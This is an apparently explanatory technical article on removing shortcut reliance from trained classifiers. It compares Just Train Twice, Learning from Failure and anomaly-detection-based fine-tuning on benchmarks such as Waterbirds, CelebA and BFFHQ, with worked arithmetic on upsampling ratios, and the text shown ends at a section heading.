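# Debiasing a trained classifier by upsampling and augmenting minority examples, compared with two-stage retraining

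## Shortcuts in training data and how reliance on them is measured

In machine learning, debiasing means reducing a trained model's dependence on a misleading pattern in its training data. A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. It can learn to rely on a *shortcut*, which is any feature that accompanies a label in most of those examples and can be used in place of the thing the label names. For example, a neural network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds can classify most photographs correctly from the background alone, but it will then misclassify a duck in a forest.

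Two common remedies for reliance on a shortcut give more weight to the rare training examples that contradict it. Two-stage retraining uses a first model only to find those examples, then trains a second model from scratch. The other method continues training the biased network (fine-tuning) on batches that include the rare examples more often and in altered copies. Comparing the two requires an explanation of how a network comes to rely on a shortcut and a measure of how much it does.

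### How ordinary training ends in a shortcut

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, it searches for the network weights θ that minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction for an example gets worse. Every example counts equally, so a kind of image that makes up 1% of the data supplies 1% of the terms in the sum.

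The standard test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds against a forest. The group sizes below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), and the test accuracies of an ERM network come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

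| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

A rule based only on the background correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. That accuracy alone does not explain why a network would adopt the rule, since a rule based on the bird could be at least as accurate.

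One condition for a network to rely on a shortcut is that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) showed this with handwritten digits tinted so that each digit nearly always had its own colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images without that correlation, against 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. When a network was instead trained to name the colour, with the digit as the available shortcut, it lost almost no accuracy (99.97% against 100%). Where the shortcut did harm, the loss on images that fit the shortcut fell quickly to almost zero during training, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only afterwards.

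*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens to the exceptions in that later phase. A large network can reach zero training error in many ways because it can memorise examples, fitting an image through peculiarities that don't help with any other. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise 240 images. A network that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in the training set whose bird it finds hard to recognise. If there are more than 240 of those, relying on the background requires less memorising.

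Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier whose input consists of one true feature, one shortcut feature and many noise features that allow it to fit individual points. Training selects the solution with the smallest weights. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions if the classifier uses the shortcut, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses a noisier true feature. When exceptions are rare enough, training therefore selects the shortcut solution, and the classifier gets at least two thirds of some group wrong. The theorem requires exceptions to be rarer than one in 2,000, far rarer than in Waterbirds, so it offers only a plausible mechanism for real networks. Their simulations with milder settings point the same way. Large models did worse on the exceptions as the majority grew and as the shortcut became less noisy relative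 to the true feature, but larger model size did no harm when the groups were equal in size.

The Waterbirds experiments of 2019 show both phases in one network. After a single pass through the data, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified 7.1% of its worst training group and 6.7% of the worst test group. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly but only 60.0% of the worst test group. We would expect a gap like this from memorising. But 60.0% is also well above 6.7%, so the network must have learned something about birds too, which suggests that reliance on a shortcut is a matter of degree.

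### Groups and the correlation level

A training example is *bias-aligned* if the shortcut gives the right label for it, as with a waterbird over water, and *bias-conflicting* if the shortcut gives the wrong one, as with a waterbird over land. A *group* consists of all examples that share the same label y and the same value a of the shortcut attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups.

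The *correlation level* ρ is the share of training examples that are bias-aligned, which is 0.95 for Waterbirds. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) uses ρ in this way. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026), ρ is instead the bias-conflicting share, so a value of 0.05 in that paper corresponds to 0.95 here.

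The correlation level does not measure how the exceptions are divided among groups, which also matters. Waterbirds has more than three times as many pictures of landbirds on water as of waterbirds on land. There are only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, few enough for a network to memorise after seeing them repeatedly.

### Average, conflicting and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that a classifier gets right. Conflicting accuracy is the same share among bias-conflicting test examples. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group, min over g of Acc(g).

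Take an invented classifier for cows and camels, with grass and sand as the shortcut, and a test set of 400 images:

| Group | Test images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (bias-aligned) | 100 | 98 |
| Camel on sand (bias-aligned) | 100 | 96 |
| Cow on sand (bias-conflicting) | 100 | 80 |
| Camel on grass (bias-conflicting) | 100 | 50 |

Average accuracy is 324 out of 400, or 81%. Conflicting accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%, and worst-group accuracy is 50%. If a debiasing method raises cows on sand from 80 to 96 and leaves camels on grass unchanged, conflicting accuracy rises to 73% but worst-group accuracy stays at 50%. When the worst group is a bias-conflicting one, conflicting accuracy is never lower than worst-group accuracy, because it averages that group with others that do at least as well.

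Average accuracy also depends on the make-up of the test set. If 95% of the test images were bias-aligned, as in a typical training set, the same classifier would score about 95%. In Waterbirds, half of the test images are bias-conflicting, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. The four accuracies in the Waterbirds table then average 97.3%, whereas the same network gets about 86% if every test image counts equally. Pastore and colleagues count every test image equally, so their ERM baseline of 91.2% is not a worse network than one with a reported 97.3%.

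None of these figures measures reliance on the shortcut directly. A group can also score badly because its images are harder or its labels are wrong, and LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds does contain incorrect labels. Class imbalance contributes too, since waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, but comparing groups within one class removes its effect. In the results of Liu and colleagues, accuracy falls by 24 percentage points for waterbirds and 26 for landbirds when the background changes from the usual one to the unusual one. The similar drops in both classes are good evidence that the background is responsible.

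### The benchmarks

Seven other datasets recur in the literature. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and gender is the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues report that ERM reaches 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, blond men, who make up 0.9% of the 162,770 training images. A single figure for the share of bias-conflicting images would be misleading here, because women who are not blond also conflict with the shortcut and are the largest group.

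Corrupted CIFAR-10 has ten object classes, and most images in a class have the same visual corruption, such as snow, fog or pixelation. Nam and colleagues built the first versions. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced another, in which 0.5, 1, 2 or 5% of examples are bias-conflicting. Pastore and colleagues also use this version. Ten objects and ten corruptions make a hundred groups, ninety of them bias-conflicting, so average accuracy on a test set without the correlation is close to accuracy on bias-conflicting examples.

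BFFHQ is a selection of face photographs. The task is to classify each face as young (10 to 29) or old (40 to 59), and the shortcut is gender. Young women and old men make up 99.5% of the training set, which leaves about 96 exceptions among 19,200 images. Lee and colleagues test classifiers only on the bias-conflicting images, which show young men and old women, because a biased classifier may get the other half right anyway and inflate the average.

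The Biased Action Recognition (BAR) dataset has images of six actions, each with a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving under water. Nam and colleagues had crowd workers sort the images, then put those that showed an action in its typical place into the training set (1,941 images) and the rest into the test set (654). By design, the original training set should have almost no bias-conflicting examples, and it has no labels to identify any. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports results on versions with 1% and 5% bias-conflicting examples.

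Two of the benchmarks are text datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity such as a religion. About 38% of the training comments are bias-conflicting, so the shortcut is much more weakly correlated with the label than in the image datasets. LaBonte and colleagues divide the data into four groups, whereas Liu and colleagues use sixteen overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, so worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is to predict "contradicts" from words such as "never". Only 1.7% of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word without being contradictions, though another 28% are contradictions that lack one.

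UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban or country, has two shortcuts, the background and an object placed beside the car. About 5% of the images are bias-conflicting for each shortcut. This figure follows from a count by Mertia and colleagues, who found that 9.5% of pairs of cars from different classes share a background. Exactly one image in such a pair must be bias-conflicting, so if c is the bias-conflicting share, 2c(1 − c) = 0.095, which gives c = 0.05. A linear classifier on features from CLIP, a large pretrained image-and-text model, correctly classifies 81.2% of the test images overall but 38.7% in the worst group.

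### Who has the shortcut labels

Methods differ in how much of the data must be labelled for the shortcut, and a fair comparison has to keep this constant. If the whole training set has shortcut labels, the bias-conflicting examples are known, and one can balance or weight the groups. But someone has to annotate every example, which for CivilComments means marking every identity that each comment mentions.

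Group labels on only the validation set, a smaller set held back for choosing settings, don't identify which training examples to emphasise. But the developer can use them to compute worst-group accuracy and choose the learning rate, stopping point and degree of emphasis accordingly. Liu and colleagues tuned their two-stage method once for worst-group validation accuracy and once for average validation accuracy. Tuning for worst-group accuracy gave a worst-group test accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 62.5% and 40.6% when tuning for average accuracy. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 images worked as well as the full one.

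Without any shortcut labels, the developer must find the exceptions by an indirect sign, such as a loss that falls late in training, and cannot use group scores to choose settings. Many published results that use no shortcut labels for training do not meet this condition. In the Waterbirds validation set, for instance, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water, so relying on the background lowers even the average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this would not happen with a random slice of the training data.

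Debiasing methods are usually compared with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which uses group labels on the training set to minimise the average loss of the worst group, max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ, instead of the average over all examples. It works well only if early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights keeps the network from fitting every training example. Liu and colleagues report 91.4% worst-group accuracy for it on Waterbirds, against 72.6% for ERM, and treat it as the upper bound for methods that don't use group labels on the training set. Pastore and colleagues list the same 91.4% as conflicting accuracy, so a method with a conflicting accuracy close to that figure may still have lower worst-group accuracy than group DRO.

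## Two-stage retraining: a second model trained on the first one's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT), published by Liu and colleagues in 2021, is one of the most widely used two-stage methods. It needs no shortcut labels on the training set. JTT first trains a network only briefly, so the network should learn the shortcut and little else. The training examples it gets wrong should therefore include most of the bias-conflicting ones. JTT then trains a second network on data that repeats the misclassified examples many times.

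### How Just Train Twice works

Stage one trains an *identification model* by ERM for T epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. T has to be small enough that the network has not yet memorised the exceptions. The *error set* E consists of every training example that the identification model misclassifies:

E = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : f_id(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

Stage two trains a *final model* to minimise a loss in which each member of the error set counts λ times:

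J(θ) = λ Σ_(i in E) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + Σ_(i not in E) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

When λ = 1, the formula reduces to ERM. The formula describes upweighting, but Liu and colleagues implement it by upsampling, so each epoch includes every error-set example λ times and every other example once. Both methods give the same sum, but the updates differ because upsampling spreads the copies of an error-set example across different batches, and the network makes many small corrections for it instead of one large one.

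Liu and colleagues tuned T and λ for worst-group validation accuracy, which gave T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for both text datasets. They used no augmentation on the two image datasets, so the final model trains on exact copies. In the sample commands published with their code, the identification model for Waterbirds trains for 300 epochs and the error set comes from epoch 60, so one run can be used for several values of T.

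### What the final model starts from

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) describes JTT as training its second model "entirely from scratch". This is true in the sense that the second model inherits no weights from the first. It takes only the list of misclassified examples from the first model.

Neither model starts from random weights. Liu and colleagues report in their appendix that every image classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet, and that every text classifier started from the pretrained language model BERT. The final model therefore begins with general visual or linguistic features but no training on the biased dataset. Fine-tuning a biased network differs from JTT in that its starting weights have been through a round of biased training as well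 as pretraining.

### The results of 2021

The table gives the worst-group test accuracy that Liu and colleagues reported. Group DRO is the only method listed that uses group labels on the training set.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

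JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, though the share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. It also lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) still lists these figures for JTT, 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, as a baseline for newer methods. The same table lists group DRO at 86.5% on Waterbirds, almost five points below the figure that Liu and colleagues used, so whether JTT appears to match group DRO depends on which published group DRO figure a paper cites.

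### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues examined the error sets using the training set's group labels, which JTT itself never uses. On Waterbirds, the worst group is waterbirds on land. The error set contained 49 of this group's 56 images, a recall of 87.5%. Its precision was only 19.1%, so about four fifths of the error set came from other groups.

Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group is in the error set, which lets us estimate the counts. The last column shows the result of repeating every error-set image 100 times.

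| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images per epoch in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 6,900 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |

The identification model is a poor detector of bias-conflicting examples. More than half of its error set is bias-aligned, nearly all of it waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance, because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images and a briefly trained network therefore leans towards predicting "landbird". The error set also contains only 37% of the landbirds on water, which are bias-conflicting.

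The upsampled data are nonetheless well suited to removing the shortcut. In the original training set, 85% of the birds over water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds over land. In the upsampled set, the shares are about 68% and 56%. The background is then nearly useless for predicting the label, so a network must use other features to reach a low loss.

Two experiments by Liu and colleagues support the view that these proportions are what matters. In one, they replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%, so it makes little difference which waterbirds on land the final model trains on repeatedly. In the other, they removed all waterbirds on water from the error set, and worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points, to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to class imbalance, but there may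 be a further reason. If λ stays at 100, removing these images leaves waterbirds at about 13% of the birds over water and 56% of those over land, so the model could still use the background as a shortcut, now associating water with landbirds and land with waterbirds.

A third experiment is stronger evidence against the usual account of JTT, that it works by finding the bias-conflicting examples. Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upsample exactly those examples. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ERM but far below JTT with its imprecise error set. The CelebA result is low because the bias-conflicting examples include 71,629 women who are not blond, already the largest group, and repeating them makes blond hair even rarer.

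### How much of the gain is class balancing

Upsampling the CelebA error set barely changes the correlation between gender and blond hair. About three quarters of the error set are blond women, who are bias-aligned. Another 9% are blond men, the worst group, and the error set contains 94.7% of them. The odds of being blond are 15 times as high for women as for men in the original data and, by the same arithmetic as for Waterbirds, about 17 times as high after upsampling with λ = 50. The overall share of blond people changes much more, rising from 15% to roughly 70%. Worst-group accuracy still improved by 34 points, and most of this gain probably came from making the rare class common.

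The same pattern is clearer in CivilComments, where each toxic group is about 8.5 times as frequent in the error set as in the training set. Since toxic comments make up 11% of the data, the error set must be around 96% toxic, and repeating it six times brings the two classes close to balance. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

The three classes in MultiNLI are equal in size, so JTT cannot gain anything by balancing them. The error set contains roughly 30% of the training data, with 67.1% recall and 2.2% precision for the worst group. JTT's improvement over ERM was smaller on MultiNLI than on the other three datasets.

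If balancing explains much of the gain, balancing the classes directly should match JTT without any identification model. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They gave each method 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and selected by worst-group validation accuracy. Their class-balancing method draws examples so that each class appears equally often in a batch on average. The figures are worst-group test accuracies.

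| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

JTT's advantage over ERM disappeared on three of the four datasets, and class balancing matched or beat JTT on all four, within the margin of error. The JTT result on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, is too noisy to show that JTT does harm there. ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, 13 points above the 2021 baseline. Liu and colleagues had tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty strength for ERM on that dataset, whereas Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range and also varied the batch size. Much of JTT's original lead on Waterbirds therefore came from a weakly tuned baseline. All of these runs used group labels for selection, so a developer without such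 labels should not expect ERM to reach 85.5%.

JTT is also slower. Idrissi and colleagues measured a median of 74 minutes per epoch for JTT, against 39 for both ERM and class balancing. Implementing JTT by duplicating images can take even longer, because with Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds settings, a stage-two epoch has about 30,000 images instead of 4,795.

### Why the identification model has to stop early

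Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. Qiu and colleagues note that an identification model trained too briefly misclassifies many ordinary examples, so the error set grows towards the whole training set. If the model trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the error set shrinks towards nothing, which makes stage two identical to ERM.

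The method thus depends on a period in which the network has learned the shortcut but not yet the exceptions. For a long time, the evidence for such a period was mainly empirical. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang and Dziugaite, 2023) proved that a model's output early in training can separate the examples that carry the shortcut from the rest. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) followed a small network through its whole training run. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries have opposite signs, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share of examples.

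They proved that the network's response to the third entry grows exponentially at the start. Once the bias-aligned examples have a low loss, the network learns little more from them, and its response to the true rule stays suppressed. At a point in training when the network would have learned the true rule without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones as the strings get longer. An error set taken at that point would contain almost all of the bias-conflicting examples and almost none of the bias-aligned ones.

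The proof covers a two-layer network that trains on fresh examples at every step, and it requires the share of bias-conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. The Waterbirds error set, which includes 136 waterbirds on water, is far from the ideal case because real classes are unequal in size and real images vary in difficulty.

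### Why recomputing the error set can do harm

Liu and colleagues tried to refine the method on Waterbirds by updating the error set as the final model improved. They trained the identification model for 50 epochs, then replaced the error set every K epochs with the final model's current mistakes, retuning all settings for each K.

| Epochs between updates (K) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
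|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

On Waterbirds, frequent updates to the error set hurt performance badly, but updating it every 50 epochs gave a slightly better result than the 86.7% of standard JTT, which keeps the set fixed. These results support a narrower claim than the one Liu and colleagues make, that keeping the set fixed is critical, at least on this dataset.

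A likely reason for the damage is that the final model's mistakes are no longer informative about the shortcut. After training on the upsampled exceptions, the model classifies many of them correctly, so they drop out of the error set and are replaced by whatever examples are now difficult for it.

A related method, CVaR DRO, trains at every step only on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it reached 75.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples varied between 1% and 10% during training, while it stayed at 19% in JTT's error set. At some points the selection included only a fifth of the waterbirds on land.

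### Learning from Failure: training both models at once

Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues published a year before JTT, also uses one network's mistakes to guide another, but it trains the two side by side. Both process the same batches. The biased network f_B minimises generalised cross-entropy, a loss that favours examples the network already gets right and so strengthens its early preference for the shortcut. The debiased network f_D minimises ordinary cross-entropy, with each example's loss multiplied by a weight W. If ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the example's cross-entropy losses under the biased and the debiased network, the weight is:

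W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

The weight lies between 0 and 1. A waterbird on water with a loss of 0.05 under the biased network and 0.45 under the debiased one gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. A waterbird on land with losses of 3.6 and 0.4 gets 3.6/4.0 = 0.9, nine times as much. The method weights examples on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into two groups, and there is no factor λ to choose. To keep the weights stable, Nam and colleagues compute them from a moving average of each example's losses.

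LfF changes its example weights throughout training, although JTT performs worse when its example weights are updated often. LfF avoids this problem by keeping a separate network that is trained to stay biased. An example that goes against the bias still has a high loss under that network after the debiased network has learned it, so its weight remains high.

This works only if the biased network stays biased. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy instead, almost all of the benefit vanished. On the coloured digits with 1% bias-conflicting examples, accuracy on a test set without the correlation was 50.3% for ERM, 74.0% for LfF and 49.9% for LfF with the ordinary loss. On their first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 22.7%, 41.4% and 25.2%. An ordinary network gradually learns the bias-conflicting examples, so its loss no longer distinguishes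 them from the rest. JTT deals with the same problem by stopping the identification model's training early.

On CelebA, LfF raised accuracy on bias-conflicting examples from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. On BAR, where the test images show actions in unusual places, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%. Both experiments started from pretrained weights, as in JTT. Unlike JTT's image experiments, they also used augmentation, with random flips on CelebA and random crops and flips on BAR. This augmentation was applied to all examples and to the ERM baseline too, so it cannot explain LfF's gain over ERM.

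In Liu and colleagues' experiments, LfF reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, both between ERM and JTT. On CivilComments it gained barely a point over ERM. Unlike JTT, LfF interleaves the updates of two models, which they say generally makes training less stable. LfF's performance also seems to vary a good deal with the implementation. *BiasFlow* (2026), which uses both LfF and JTT as baselines, warns that its results for some methods differ materially from the published ones, particularly for LfF on CelebA.

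## Fine-tuning the biased model on rebalanced and augmented batches

Model Debiasing with Anomaly Detection (MoDAD), the method of Pastore and colleagues, continues training an ordinary ERM network that is already biased, whereas JTT discards its biased network and keeps only a list of its mistakes. Like JTT, MoDAD first estimates which training examples are bias-conflicting. It does this with a separate, deliberately biased network, selecting images whose features in that network are unusual for their class. It then fine-tunes the ERM network on batches in which the suspected bias-conflicting images outnumber all others by four to one.

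Pastore and colleagues regard an already biased model as the realistic starting point when nobody knows about the bias in advance. Developers often discover that a model has learned a shortcut only after it fails. However, fine-tuning doesn't reduce computation much. On BFFHQ, MoDAD trains the identification network for 30 epochs and fine-tunes for 50, in addition to the ERM training that produced the starting network.

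### The debiasing step as an algorithm

The debiasing step needs the training set, a network already trained on it with ERM, and the identification step's guesses about which examples are bias-conflicting. Below, *flagged* examples are those guessed to be bias-conflicting.

1. Count the flagged examples, N_c, and the unflagged examples, N_a.
2. Give each flagged example the sampling weight 1/N_c and each unflagged example the weight 1/N_a.
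3. Load the weights of the ERM network and leave all layers free to change.
4. Draw B examples with replacement, each with a probability proportional to its sampling weight.
5. For each flagged example in the draw, add three augmented copies with the same label.
6. Compute the average cross-entropy loss over the enlarged batch and update the network.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a fixed number of epochs.

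The flagged examples have a total sampling weight of N_c × 1/N_c = 1, and so do the unflagged ones, so on average half of the draws are flagged, however rare the flagged examples are. Each flagged draw then becomes four images while each unflagged draw remains one, which produces the 4:1 ratio and enlarges the batch from B to about 2.5B images.

Pastore and colleagues used these settings:

| Dataset | Network | Batch size B | Images after step 5 | Fine-tuning epochs |
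|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 256 | 640 | 100 |
| BAR | ResNet-18 | 256 | 640 | 50 |
| BFFHQ | ResNet-18 | 64 | 160 | 50 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 128 | 320 | 50 |

The optimiser is AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Its initial learning rate is 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate used to train the ERM network. The low rate keeps the network closer to its starting point, but the weights can still change a lot. AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. The BFFHQ run has about 15,000 updates, so at a constant rate a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign could move by 0.15, which is large compared with most weights in a ResNet.

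Pastore and colleagues balance the classes when they train the starting network, but the fine-tuning sampler uses only the flags, so class imbalance can return. On Waterbirds, if identification were perfect, waterbirds would make up about 23% of the fine-tuning images, the same as in the raw data.

Fine-tuning runs for a fixed number of epochs without early stopping, because a developer cannot assume that a validation set will reveal the shortcut. For example, Pastore and colleagues describe the 1,000 validation images in BFFHQ as evenly spread over age and gender, but *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) describes all 1,000 as bias-aligned. If the second description is right, stopping at the highest validation accuracy would favor a model that relies on gender.

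### A worked example on BFFHQ

Suppose the identification step finds exactly the 96 bias-conflicting images among BFFHQ's 19,200, so that N_c = 96 and N_a = 19,104. Each draw then picks a given conflicting image with probability 1/192 and a given aligned image with probability 1/38,208.

A batch of 64 draws contains about 32 conflicting and 32 aligned images. Step 5 adds 96 augmented copies of the conflicting images, bringing their total to 128. The 32 conflicting draws include about 27 different photographs, so a single batch covers more than a quarter of the conflicting images in the dataset. In ERM with the same batch size and no balancing, about 73% of batches contain no conflicting images.

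Pastore and colleagues don't give the number of draws per epoch. With the usual choice of one draw per training image, an epoch has 300 batches and 9,600 draws of conflicting images. The sampler then draws each conflicting image about 100 times per epoch, and the network processes it 400 times, counting augmented copies. The network processes each aligned image only 0.5 times per epoch on average, and about 60% of aligned images don't appear in a given epoch. Over 50 epochs, each conflicting image appears 20,000 times and each aligned image 25 times.

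The table compares this with ERM and with a hypothetical JTT run. That run assumes a perfect error set and uses λ = 100, the duplication factor Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds. They did not test JTT on BFFHQ.

| Per epoch on BFFHQ | ERM | JTT, λ = 100 | MoDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances of each conflicting image | 1 | 100 | 400 |
| Appearances of each aligned image | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Relative weight of a conflicting image | 1 | 100 | 796 |
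| Conflicting share of all images processed | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Images processed | 19,200 | 28,704 | 48,000 |

The relative weight does not depend on the number of draws. With perfect identification it is

4 × N_a / N_c = 4ρ / (1 − ρ),

which gives 76 at a correlation level of 0.95, 196 at 0.98 and 796 at 0.995. MoDAD thus emphasises the exceptions in Waterbirds slightly less than JTT does, and the figure of almost 800 for BFFHQ reflects how rare its exceptions are. The developer has to tune JTT's λ, whereas MoDAD's weight follows from the number of flagged examples.

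Total repetition also depends on the length of training. Liu and colleagues train on Waterbirds for up to 300 epochs, so an image in JTT's error set can appear 30,000 times. In MoDAD's 50 epochs, a flagged Waterbirds image appears about 2,000 times, three quarters of them as augmented copies.

### What a 4:1 ratio does to the shortcut

A shortcut attribute stops helping a classifier predict the label at a ratio of conflicting to aligned images that depends on the number of labels. Suppose there are K equally common labels and K attribute values, each value usually occurs with a different label, and the exceptions are spread evenly. If a share s of the images in a batch is bias-aligned, an image with a given attribute value has that value's usual label with probability s, and each of the other labels with probability (1 − s)/(K − 1). These probabilities are equal when s = 1/K, so the balanced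 ratio of conflicting to aligned images is (K − 1):1, which is 1:1 for two labels and 9:1 for ten.

| Conflicting to aligned images | Two labels: usual / other | Ten labels: usual / each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1:199 (raw data, ρ = 0.995) | 99.5% / 0.5% | 99.5% / 0.06% |
| 1:1 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 5.6% |
| 4:1 | 20% / 80% | 20% / 8.9% |
| 9:1 | 10% / 90% | 10% / 10% |

A 4:1 ratio reverses the correlation in BFFHQ. Nearly all the women in the raw data are young, but about 80% of those in the enlarged batches are old. A network could classify 80% of such a batch correctly by learning the opposite of the original shortcut. The added copies cause this reversal, because the sampler alone would have balanced the two attributes.

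The same happens in Waterbirds. Drawing conflicting and aligned images equally often makes waterbirds 23% of the images with water backgrounds and 23% of those with land backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label. Adding three copies of each conflicting image changes these shares to about 7% over water and 55% over land, so a water background becomes evidence for a landbird.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the 4:1 ratio is too low to remove the correlation. Each corruption is still 2.25 times as likely to occur with its usual class as with any other given class. The correlation is weaker than in the raw data, but a network that relied on it would classify 20% of the batch correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

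The calculation does not apply to BAR, because the unusual settings for one action are not the usual settings for others. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) lists climbing on an ice cliff, diving indoors and racing on ice among BAR's bias-conflicting examples. If ice cliffs appear only in pictures of climbing, they predict the label as reliably as rock walls do, whatever the ratio. Upsampling these pictures makes the network associate climbing with more than one setting, which may weaken its reliance on rock walls, but it cannot make the setting uninformative about the label.

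Pastore and colleagues don't explain why they add three copies, and they don't test other numbers. Still, their results show no sign of a reversed shortcut. After fine-tuning on BFFHQ, the network correctly classified 83.5% of the test set and 68.3% of its bias-conflicting half, which implies almost 99% accuracy on the bias-aligned half, where a network that had learned the opposite rule would have done badly.

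Errors in the identification step may be one reason. The detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.75 on BFFHQ. If precision and recall were both 0.75, about 32 of the 128 flagged images in an enlarged batch would be bias-aligned. The batch would then contain 96 bias-conflicting and 64 bias-aligned images, a ratio of 1.5:1, which is much closer to balance. With ten classes, such errors move the batch away from balance. The F1 score on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.95 is 0.81, so by the same reasoning about 35% of the images in a batch would be bias-aligned. Each corruption would then be almost five times as likely to appear with its usual class as with any other single class.

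### Why image counts overstate the influence of rare examples

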